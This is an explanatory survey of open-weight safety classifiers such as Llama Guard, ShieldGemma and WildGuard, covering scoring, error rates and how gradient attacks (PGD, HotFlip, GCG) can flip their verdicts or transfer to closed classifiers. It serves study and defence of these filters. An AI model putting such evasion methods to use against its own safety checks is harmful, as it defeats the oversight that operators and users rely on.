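# Open-weight safety classifiers and the attacks that use their gradients

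## What a safety classifier does, and what open weights expose

A safety classifier is a model that reads what a user sends to an AI system, or what the system replies, and labels it safe or unsafe under a policy. Many papers call it a guard model or a guardrail. Companies run such classifiers alongside the main model, which answers the user. Most recent classifiers are language models that their developers have retrained specifically to classify text.

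Websites had moderation tools well before chatbots. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta built a new classifier because the existing tools did not distinguish a user's words from a machine's, each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could use them only through the provider's interface and could not retrain them. Meta therefore published its classifier's weights, the learned numbers inside the model. Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and others have since done the same. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it, alter it and calculate how its score responds to small changes in the input. That calculation is used both to repair classifiers and to evade them.

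### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. The software around the chatbot first sends the question to a safety classifier, often with a list of forbidden categories. This step is called prompt classification. If the classifier labels the question "unsafe", the system can refuse without passing it to the main model. Otherwise, the main model writes an answer. The classifier then checks that answer, usually together with the question, and the system either releases the answer or replaces it with a refusal. This second step is called response classification. One classifier can do both jobs. In Llama Guard, changing the wording of the instructions switches the model between the two.

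The tiger example comes from Inan and colleagues, who use it to show that checking prompts and checking answers are different tasks. The question is harmless, but the answer in their example is to steal a tiger from the zoo, which falls under criminal planning. A system that checked only prompts would have released that answer. The reverse also happens, when a harmful question gets a polite refusal. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and had four models answer them; 45% of the answers they kept were unsafe. Two of the four models were copies edited to remove their refusals, so ordinary chatbots would presumably have produced fewer unsafe answers.

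Agents run code and change files, so a check on their response may come too late to prevent damage. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) therefore treats the check on the user's query as the main defence. The response check is a backup for threats that enter later, for instance through a document the agent retrieves or a tool's output.

A flag can lead to actions other than refusal. The system in *SHIELD* (2025) can block a request, forward it, or reframe it towards safe educational content. If several categories apply, it takes the strictest action.

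Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests, and to a user the two kinds of refusal can look identical. A trained refusal comes from the main model's own weights, while a classifier's verdict is the output of a separate model, and ordinary software then acts on it. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) keeps its moderation rules in a configuration file so that the operator can revise them, or swap the main model, without retraining anything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes trained refusals and classifiers as layers of one defence. An input that gets past a prompt classifier must still draw a harmful answer from the main model, and that answer must pass the response check. An experiment that fools a classifier tested in isolation has therefore not produced any harmful text.

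### From two logits to a verdict

A classifier's verdict begins as numbers. For each possible answer the model computes a logit, a raw score with no fixed scale. Say that "unsafe" receives 2.0 and "safe" receives 0.5. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the constant *e* to each score and divides by the total:

P(unsafe) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82

The probability depends only on the gap between the logits, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82. The gap, here 1.5, is the log-odds, or the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are therefore about 4.5 to 1 in favour of "unsafe".

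A threshold then turns the probability into a decision, and the operator can change the threshold without changing the model. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags any input with a gap above zero, including this one. At 0.9, the gap would have to exceed about 2.2, so the same input passes.

*Shieldstral* (2026) applies this procedure to the words "yes" and "no" and sets the threshold at 0.5. For Llama Guard, the operator reads the score from the probability of the first word of the answer, "safe" or "unsafe". The formula in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's image classifier, uses the same ratio but adds a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the contrast between "Yes" and "No", and a constant, which pulls every score towards 0.5.

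A score of 0.82 means an 82% chance that the input is harmful only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 82% of inputs with this score are harmful. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested calibration by grouping verdicts by the model's confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. Every public classifier they tested was off by more than 30 percentage points on at least one kind of input outside its training, such as agent logs or policies from an outside source. This error affects operators who use the score to decide whether to block an input, pass it or send it to a human reviewer.

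### Error rates

In 1996 the residents of Scunthorpe in England could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter caught four letters inside the town's name, as Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall. This is a false positive, a harmless item that the filter flags. The opposite error, a harmful item that gets through, is a false negative. Researchers summarise the two with four measures:

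- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 900 harmful prompts and misses 100. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are correct, so precision is about 4% and F1 is about 0.08. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

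This doesn't show up in benchmarks because a large share of their items are harmful. On *TRACE*, where 57% of prompts are unsafe, the same classifier with the same two error rates would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94. Published F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to the number of false alarms in ordinary traffic. Error rates carry over from benchmarks better, though not perfectly. On prompts, Wu and colleagues found the best balance in PolyGuard-8B, a multilingual classifier from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, with 90.4% recall and a false positive rate of 9.1%. If those rates held for the million prompts above, the classifier would flag about 91,000 harmless prompts, and roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct.

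One remedy is to run a small, fast classifier first and have a slower model check only the prompts it flags. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm, using small classifiers with high recall followed by a reasoning model. In the example, the second model would have to check 20,880 prompts instead of a million. If it kept all 900 harmful ones and cleared 95% of the false alarms, precision would rise from 4% to 47%. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

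The operator can also change what counts as unsafe by choosing how to treat doubtful cases. *ReasoningShield* (2025) has a label for "potentially harmful" content, and counting that label as safe raised its precision on one test from 0.830 to 0.964 but lowered its recall. The models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, have a similar middle label, "controversial". The largest model scores an F1 of 68.9 on the ToxicChat benchmark when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 82.8 when it counts as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, however, it scores 91.4 when the label counts as unsafe and 76.0 when it counts as safe. The two benchmarks' annotators evidently had different standards for what is unsafe, so some of a classifier's apparent errors are disagreements about policy.

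### How classifiers differ

Safety classifiers differ most visibly in what they read. Most read prompts and responses, some read images, and a newer group reads the queries, tool calls or whole logs of agents. A classifier that does well on one format often doesn't do well on another. Pham and colleagues describe how the same attempt to leak protected data can appear as a direct request or as a tool call deep in an agent's log, and a classifier that catches the request may miss the tool call.

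A safety classifier can learn its policy in training or receive it at run time. In the traditional method, as OpenAI explains, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns from the labels without receiving the policy's text. Changing the policy then requires new labels and new training. A run-time classifier takes the policy as part of its input, so the operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. However, OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own run-time model. Llama Guard is hard to place in either group. It receives its category list as text with every request, and Inan and colleagues report success with new lists and no retraining, but Wu and colleagues class the whole series as lacking support for custom categories.

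Classifiers also differ in the form and speed of their output. Some write a label as text, and *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a numeric risk score next to the category. Others derive a score from one token (a word or piece of a word), as in the logit example. Reasoning models write out an argument before the verdict, which lets a human inspect it but takes time. The fastest designs replace written output with a small classification head, a layer that turns the model's internal numbers directly into scores. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports 45 to 57 milliseconds per check in this mode. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses encoders, which are smaller models that take in the whole text at once and score a list of candidate labels. They typically need less than 30 milliseconds for about 1,000 tokens, and the smallest needs less than 10.

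A classifier's speed determines when it can check a response. If it needs the finished response, the operator must either make the user wait or show unchecked text. Streaming classifiers check the response as it is generated, sentence by sentence in *SentGuard* (2026) and token by token in one version of Qwen3Guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses a model that processes text strictly from left to right, so a single pass gives a verdict for every partial response.

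| Family | Reads | Source of the policy | Form of the answer | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Prompts, responses; images in some versions | Training, with the category list repeated in the input | Written label, with a score from its first token | After the text |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Prompts, responses; images in version 2 | Training | One-token score | After the text |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | Prompts, responses | Training | Written labels, including whether the response is a refusal | After the text |
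| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Messages, responses, whole chats | Run time | Reasoning, then a verdict | After the text |
| Shieldstral | Prompts, responses, images | Run time, as a yes/no question | One-token score | After the text |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (Alibaba) | Prompts, responses | Training | Written label with three levels | After the text |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (Alibaba) | Prompts, responses | Training | Classification head | During the text |
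| SingGuard-NSFA (Ant Group) | Queries to agents, agents' responses | Training | Reasoning or classification heads | After each query or response |
| Opir (Knowledgator and Wordcab) | Prompts, responses | Training, with candidate labels in the input | Encoder scores | After the text |

### Open weights and kinds of access

A model has open weights when anyone may download its parameters, whether or not anything else about it is public. OpenAI and Alibaba release their classifiers under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but trained them on in-house data, whereas Ai2 has also published WildGuard's training set.

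Security researchers group attackers by what they know. An attacker with white-box access knows a model's architecture and weights, which is enough to calculate gradients. A gradient lists how fast a score changes as each input number changes. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division for attacks that aim at a wrong verdict. A black-box attacker learns more from a service that returns a score of 0.82 than from one that returns only "unsafe". If a chatbot simply declines, the attacker can't tell whether the classifier or the main model was responsible.

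An operator who deploys an open classifier unchanged gives every attacker white-box access to that part of the system. Other parts may stay hidden, such as the threshold, the main model and, for a run-time classifier, the policy text. But the policy is sometimes public too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, and if a developer adopts one word for word, both the classifier and its policy are public.

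An attacker can also use an open model to target a closed classifier. The attacker looks for a perturbation, which is a change to an input meant to alter the verdict, on the open model and then tries it on the closed one. A perturbation that also works on a second model is said to transfer. Most of the 18 classifiers in *TRACE* descend from the Llama or Qwen families, and some developers start from another team's finished classifier. This shared ancestry is a reason to suspect that perturbations will transfer, but only a test on the second model can establish it.

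Open weights let defenders run a classifier on their own machines, which keeps private conversations in-house and avoids a provider's fees and rate limits. Defenders can also audit the classifier. Wu and colleagues did this and found that the ShieldGemma models flag far too much harmless text, while Llama Guard 4 misses too much harmful text. Defenders can adapt the classifier as well. Pham and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model further on 1,000 cases in several formats. This raised its F1 by an average of 45 points across three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats and barely changed its scores on standard prompts and responses. The *SingGuard-NSFA* team left Llama Guard 3 frozen and trained new classification heads on top of it. The result beat every other outside classifier on the team's own agent-security benchmarks. Both projects needed access to the model's internals, which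 a hosted service does not normally provide.

Attackers who download a classifier can test it privately and as often as they like. They avoid the accounts, rate limits and logs of a hosted classifier, whose operator may notice a customer who sends thousands of slight variations on one request. The developer cannot recall or patch a downloaded copy, so an attacker can study an old version for as long as some service still runs it.

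Anyone who has the weights can also compute how fast the gap between the two logits, which was 1.5 in the earlier example, would grow or shrink as each number encoding the input changes. There are often many thousands of these numbers, and one backward pass through the network gives the rate for all of them. Approximating those rates without the weights would take a great many queries.

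## How a gradient finds a classifier's errors

The gap of 1.5 between the two logits could come from a very simple classifier. Suppose that it reads three numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant, called the bias. The weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the bias is −0.5 and the input is (1, 0.5, 1):

log-odds of "unsafe" = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5

This again gives a probability of 0.82, so at a threshold of 0.5 the system flags the input. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, so raising the first number by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, while raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1.

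Now suppose that an attacker wants the verdict "safe" and may change each number by at most 0.5. The best choice is to move each number against the sign of its weight, so the first and third go down and the second goes up. The input becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5):

log-odds of "unsafe" = (2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) − 0.5 = −0.25

The probability drops to 0.44 and the input passes. Of the eight ways to move each of the three numbers up or down by 0.5, only this one flips the verdict.

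A classifier's gradient doesn't indicate which verdict is correct. If an attacker uses the gradient to change a harmful input until the classifier labels it safe, the new verdict is an error only if the input is still harmful. A harmful image, for example, is still harmful if its pixel values change but it looks the same to a person. A developer can use the gradient in the same way to find an input that the classifier misjudges, then add it to the training data with the right label.

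### Small changes to many inputs

With three inputs, the attacker had to change each number a lot. Real inputs are much longer, and that makes the attacker's job easier. Take a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs whose weights are all 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If the attacker moves every input by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score, the changes add up:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

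A score of 1.5 becomes −1.5, and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.82 to 0.18. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03, which is a hundredth as large and leaves the probability at about 0.81 or 0.82. A classifier can therefore be stable under random noise and still fail under a chosen change of the same size.

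This explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which argued that tiny changes can fool image classifiers because the networks behave too much like the linear classifier above. Researchers already knew that such changes worked, but many had suspected that the networks were too irregular. In a linear classifier, if each of *n* inputs moves by ε and the weights have an average size of *m*, the score shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, so the shift grows with *n* even when ε stays the same.

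They tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after they changed every pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction the gradient gave. A person can still read the altered digits, though the change is easy to see. Deep networks that classify photographs can fail after much smaller changes. In a well-known example from the same work, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to see. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reproduces this example.

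Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network from gradient-based attacks. A deeper network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images they had altered using its gradient. Networks trained on randomly altered images did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on gradient-altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

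### What one backward pass provides

In a linear classifier, anyone with the weights can read the gradient off directly. A neural network has many layers, and the rates multiply from one layer to the next. If one layer turns an input *x* into 3*x* and the next layer doubles that, the output changes six times as fast as *x*. A backward pass starts from the score and multiplies the rates layer by layer back to the input. The calculations for all the inputs share intermediate results, so one pass gives all 10,000 rates and takes as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. An attacker uses these rates to adjust the input. Developers train networks with the same procedure, but they compute the rates for the weights and adjust those instead.

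Without the weights, an attacker would have to change the inputs slightly, one at a time, and query the classifier after each change, which takes about 10,000 queries for a single gradient. In a neural network, the gradient also changes when the inputs change.

Some attacks need less computation and don't use gradients, but they don't always work. In *SelfGrader* (2026), for example, a random search for text that would make Llama Guard answer "safe" did little better than the original prompts.

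### Projected gradient descent on images

Because a network's gradient changes as the input changes, a single large step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α × sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

- xₜ is the image after *t* steps, written as a list of pixel values. The search begins at the original image or at a random point close to it.
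- θ stands for the classifier's weights, which stay fixed.
- y is the correct label, here "unsafe".
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.20 at a probability of 0.82 and 0.83 at 0.44.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry.
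- α is the step size, the amount by which each pixel value moves in one step.
- Π is the projection. It takes any value that has moved too far from the original and sets it to the nearest permitted value.

The symbol ε denotes the limit on the total change, and a common choice is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software then rescales them to the range 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by up to eight levels in either direction. If a value starts at 100, each step is three levels and the sign is always positive, the value goes to 103, 106 and then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108.

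On the rescaled range, 8/255 is about 0.031, close to the 0.03 in the example with 10,000 inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are many more small changes to add up. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) used limits of 8/255 and 16/255 to make open image classifiers flag harmless pictures. For this attack, y in the formula is set to "safe", so the same steps push the verdict away from "safe".

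PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step method by Goodfellow and colleagues that moves every pixel by the whole of ε at once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the repeated version the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), though they credit it to an earlier paper. To test whether PGD finds the worst permitted change or gets stuck at a mediocre one, they ran it on each of five images from 100,000 random starting points within the limit. The runs ended at clearly different images but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

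If the conjecture holds, a classifier that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient attacks within the same limit. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their runs could have missed a few isolated points with much higher loss. They also worked with small networks that classified digits and tiny photographs, which differ greatly from a modern safety classifier with billions of weights. Fox and colleagues warn that PGD can make a weak defence look strong if the tester uses too few steps or a badly chosen step size.

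### Estimating the effect of a word swap

A pixel value can go from 100 to 101, but no word is partway between "good" and "nice". A language model converts each token in its fixed vocabulary into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient for those numbers and shift them slightly, but the result will almost never be the embedding of a real token, so nobody could type it into a chatbot.

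*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied the gradient to real text by representing each position as a row with one entry for every possible symbol. The entry for the symbol present is 1, and the others are 0. The network's formulas also accept values such as 0.9 and 0.1, although no text corresponds to them, so a backward pass can give a rate of change for every entry. The estimated effect of a swap is the rate for the new symbol minus the rate for the old one. A prompt of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million possible single swaps. One backward pass estimates the effects of all of them, whereas measuring them exactly would take about two million runs of the classifier.

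These are only estimates, because a gradient is accurate close to the starting point and a swap is a jump. For example, the function f(z) = z² has a value of 1 and a slope of 2 at z = 1. For a small move to z = 0.9, the slope gives an estimate of 0.8, close to the true value of 0.81. For a jump to z = −1, it gives 1 − (2 × 2) = −3, but the true value is still 1. An attacker who trusted such an estimate would make a useless swap, so the attacker has to run the model to check each promising swap.

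Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) combines the estimate and the check. It uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, building on *HotFlip* and a later method called AutoPrompt, and applied it to chatbots' trained refusals. GCG also has uses unrelated to attacks. For example, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) used it to look for the text behind a generated picture.

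*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the gradient's shortlist of swaps while searching for short texts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 such features, it compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their actual effects. The shortlisted swaps that helped were split almost equally between high and low rankings, although the high-ranked ones brought larger gains. Drawing swaps from the model's own word predictions instead revealed many improvements that the gradient had undervalued, often involving punctuation and formatting.

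Separate GCG runs from the same starting text also ended with quite different results. The median spread was 20% of the feature's strongest activation on ordinary text. By contrast, the PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended with nearly equal losses. The two experiments measured different things, but they suggest that a failed gradient search is weaker evidence of robustness for a text classifier than for an image classifier.

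One remedy is to consider only swaps where the estimate should be reliable. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, restricts its search to tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's.

Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a photograph altered within 8/255 still shows the same scene. If a swap makes a harmful request harmless, "safe" is the correct verdict and the attacker has found no error. Ebrahimi and colleagues faced this problem with a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They allowed only swaps between words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, and one or two swaps fooled the classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

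Changing single letters preserves meaning much better. A news classifier that read text letter by letter labelled a sentence about the centenary of Soweto, a township in South Africa, as world news with 57% confidence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the last letter of "mood" in that sentence, the classifier chose science and technology with 95% confidence. By changing at most 10% of the letters, they could make it mislabel more than 90% of the test articles with at least 90% confidence. Human readers hardly noticed a difference, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Today's safety classifiers read tokens instead of letters and are far larger, so these percentages don't apply to them.

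### Where sampled text stops the gradient

When a prompt classifier takes its score from the first token of its answer, the gradient has an unbroken path from the score back to the input, because the classifier computes the score before it writes anything. The path from a response classifier's score back to the user's prompt is less direct, because it runs through the text that the main model wrote.

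The break comes when the main model chooses a word. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.3, and writes "yes" because the number is below 0.6. If a slight change in the numbers encoding the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.59, the software still writes "yes" and the classifier's score stays the same, so its rate of change is zero. If the probability drops below 0.3, the software writes "no" instead and the score jumps. The gradient doesn't indicate which way to change the prompt in either case.

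Most response classifiers also read the prompt, so the gradient has a second path, from the score to the classifier's own copy of the prompt. The gradient along this path shows how new wording would change the verdict if the response stayed the same. It doesn't account for changes in the response, though the main model might answer the new wording quite differently.

In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) used an approximation to get the gradient past the break. They were red teaming, which means searching for prompts that draw unsafe responses so that developers can fix the model. During the search, they replaced each chosen word with a weighted blend of words, usually made up mostly of one word. The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass from the classifier through the response to the prompt. This method found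 more prompts that drew unsafe responses than one that learned only from the classifier's scores. However, it needs the weights of both the classifier and the main model, so an attacker who has only the open classifier cannot use it on a service with a private main model. Wichers and colleagues also limited the search to six tokens in the prompt and four in the response.

The gradient also led Wichers and colleagues to the classifier's errors. In the basic version of their method, 71% of the prompts succeeded according to the classifier that guided the search, but only 33% did according to a larger, independent classifier. The first classifier sometimes flagged a harmless response because the prompt was unsafe, so they tried a version in which it saw only the response. An experiment that uses the same classifier to guide a search and count its successes will tend to overcount them.

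Classifiers that reason before they answer, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and *Reflect-Guard* (2026), have a similar break in the gradient because they choose each word of their reasoning the same way a main model chooses the words of a response. An attacker with the weights can hold one piece of reasoning fixed and compute how the verdict depends on the input, but this gradient doesn't account for how a changed input may change the reasoning.

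A plain gradient therefore seems a poorer guide to the errors of a reasoning classifier than to those of a classifier that answers in one token, though this is an inference from how the models work, not a measured result. It doesn't mean that a reasoning classifier makes fewer errors. Fox and colleagues describe a common mistake called gradient masking, in which a defence makes useful gradients hard to find and its developers conclude that it is robust. Such defences often fail against random search, perturbations that transfer from another model, or adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence. A convincing test of a reasoning classifier would have to include all three.

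## Llama Guard and classifiers trained on a fixed list of hazards

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a language model that reads a conversation and a numbered list of harm categories, called a hazard taxonomy. It then writes a short label whose first token gives the verdict. Many developers of open classifiers have followed this design. Some of these classifiers also accept an edited list, but their training examples follow the original one.

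### The four parts of a Llama Guard task

Inan and colleagues built every task for the model from four parts:

- The guidelines are numbered categories, each with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe. The original list has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.
- An instruction tells the model whether to judge the user's messages or the AI's.
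- The conversation follows, with one or more turns.
- The output format asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories.

The correct output for the answer in the tiger example is "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning. To get a separate score for each category, an operator can run the model once per category, with only that category in the list, and read the probability of the first token each time.

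Llama Guard's list of hazards is part of its input, so the same message can get different scores under different lists. An attacker who downloads Llama Guard but doesn't know how an operator has edited the list can only approximate the gradient for that operator's system.

Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 3 keeps this structure and adds rules about the conversation. The model judges only the last message, from either the user or the AI, so the operator must leave out the AI's reply when judging a user's message. To judge a reply, the operator must include the user's message as context.

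### Training the model to read its list

Inan and colleagues started from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. They kept only the first message of each and had an internal Llama model write new responses, both cooperative ones and refusals. Meta's red team then labelled every prompt and response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing. About half of the prompts were safe. Of the unsafe ones, 3,915 were about criminal planning, but only 166 were about guns and 89 about self-harm.

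The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make the correct answer more probable, and went through the training data about once.

If the list of categories were the same in every example, the model could learn to ignore it. Suppose a training prompt asks for help with a burglary and violates only the criminal planning category. The team sometimes deleted some of the other categories at random and left the correct answer as "unsafe". At other times they deleted criminal planning and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had memorised that burglary is unsafe would get this example wrong. They also shuffled the numbering, so criminal planning could be category 3 in one example and category 5 in the next, and the model had to look up the code in the list.

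An operator can permit a topic by deleting its category, but the original taxonomy makes some deletions ambiguous. Its criminal planning category covers only crimes that fit no other category, so if an operator deletes the guns category, a request to buy a gun illegally arguably becomes criminal planning. In training, however, a prompt that violated only the guns category was labeled "safe" when that category was removed. The model may therefore classify requests as safe that the edited list still forbids.

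On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. AUPRC summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test set.

Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard only on English data, so they don't guarantee good performance in other languages. They also warn of prompt injection, in which text inside the conversation acts as an instruction to the classifier. This is a risk because Llama Guard receives its instructions and the user's words as one continuous text.

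### From six categories to fourteen

Llama Guard 2 is an 8-billion-parameter classifier based on Llama 3. According to *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026), versions 2 and 3 of Llama Guard support the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. A shared list lets developers train and test classifiers on the same categories.

The default list for Llama Guard 3 has 13 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content and elections. Meta also describes a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, for attempts to misuse a tool that runs code. The text models have 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and the smaller one can run on a user's device. An 11-billion-parameter version, Llama Guard 3 Vision, also accepts images.

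The new list moves some hazards to different categories and changes what counts as unsafe. Making unlicensed firearms now falls under non-violent crimes, while the weapons category is for weapons of mass destruction. Both lists have a self-harm category, but under the original guideline, if a user expressed an intent to self-harm, any response that didn't link to health resources was unsafe. The description for Llama Guard 3 forbids only content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm, so a supportive reply without such a link could be unsafe under the old list but safe under the new one.

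*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, includes Llama Guard 4, a newer version with 12 billion parameters, in its comparison. Llama Guard 4's F1 ranges from 51.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, to 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of simple safety probes.

Kim tested whether classifiers need the whole conversation. He fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 and two other models on 779 long conversations, either in full or as a bulleted list of only the user's messages. The list reduced the amount of text to check by about 94%. On a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, Llama Guard's recall dropped from 75.1% to 24.1%, while Qwen3Guard's rose from 54.9% to 93.8%. The results suggest that a format that helps one classifier detect attacks can make another much worse at it, though recall doesn't measure how many harmless conversations the models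 flagged.

### What other developers changed

If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a program), a chatbot might explain the command or wrongly refuse. Both responses are harmless, so a classifier that judges only harm can't tell them apart. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a classifier to answer three yes/no questions at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. The classifier is built on Mistral 7B and doesn't output a harm category.

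WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, many of which GPT-4 labelled. When people checked 500 of these labels, they agreed with 92% of those for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and only 82% for harmful responses. The set includes many jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. It also includes harmless prompts in similar disguises, so the model doesn't learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful. When Rao and colleagues left the artificially disguised prompts out of training, F1 on disguised test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1.

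WildGuard's developers also tested it as a filter for Tulu 2, an open chatbot, using 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all disguised. Without a filter, 79.8% of the harmful prompts succeeded. WildGuard lowered this to 2.4%, and Llama Guard 2 lowered it to 53.1%. With WildGuard, the system refused one of the 250 harmless prompts (0.4%). But WildGuard had an advantage because its developers had created many of its training prompts with the method that produced the test prompts.

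*ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a Google classifier that checks for one kind of harm at a time and comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each query contains a single rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the score compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", as in ShieldGemma 2. The operator gets an overall verdict by running a query for each of six harm types and taking the highest score, and can set a different threshold for each type.

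Checking six harms separately takes more computation and gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text and the errors were independent, the combined system would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. But an attacker would have to push all six scores below their thresholds. The gradient of the highest score only shows how to lower the score that is highest at that moment, so the attacker might lower one score and raise another.

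The ShieldGemma team generated most of their data with language models. To choose which examples to label, they grouped similar texts together and favoured those for which an existing model gave a probability of violation close to 0.5. Three people labelled each selected example. For fairness, the team also made copies of examples with one group swapped for another, such as a different nationality, and kept the original labels. They trained on 10,500 examples, about as many as Meta had used for Llama Guard.

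According to Kim, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard has 13 critical risk categories and a "Needs Caution" label for less clear cases. An earlier NVIDIA classifier, Aegis-Guard, came in a defensive version that counted such cases as unsafe and a permissive version that counted them as safe. In the Tulu 2 experiment, the defensive version let 12.4% of the harmful prompts succeed but caused 16.0% of the harmless ones to be refused. The permissive version let 32.7% of the harmful prompts succeed and caused 3.6% of the harmless ones to be refused. IBM's Granite Guardian covers broader risks, including answers that the retrieved documents do not support.

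| Classifier | What one query checks | What the model writes | When the system flags the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | All listed categories | "Safe" or "unsafe", then category codes | The label is "unsafe", or its probability exceeds a threshold |
| WildGuard | Harm in the prompt, refusal, harm in the response | Three yes/no answers | The answer for harm in the prompt or response is "yes" |
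| ShieldGemma | One harm type | "Yes" or "No" | The highest score over all harm types exceeds a threshold |
| Granite Guardian | One named risk | "Yes" or "No" | The answer is "Yes" |
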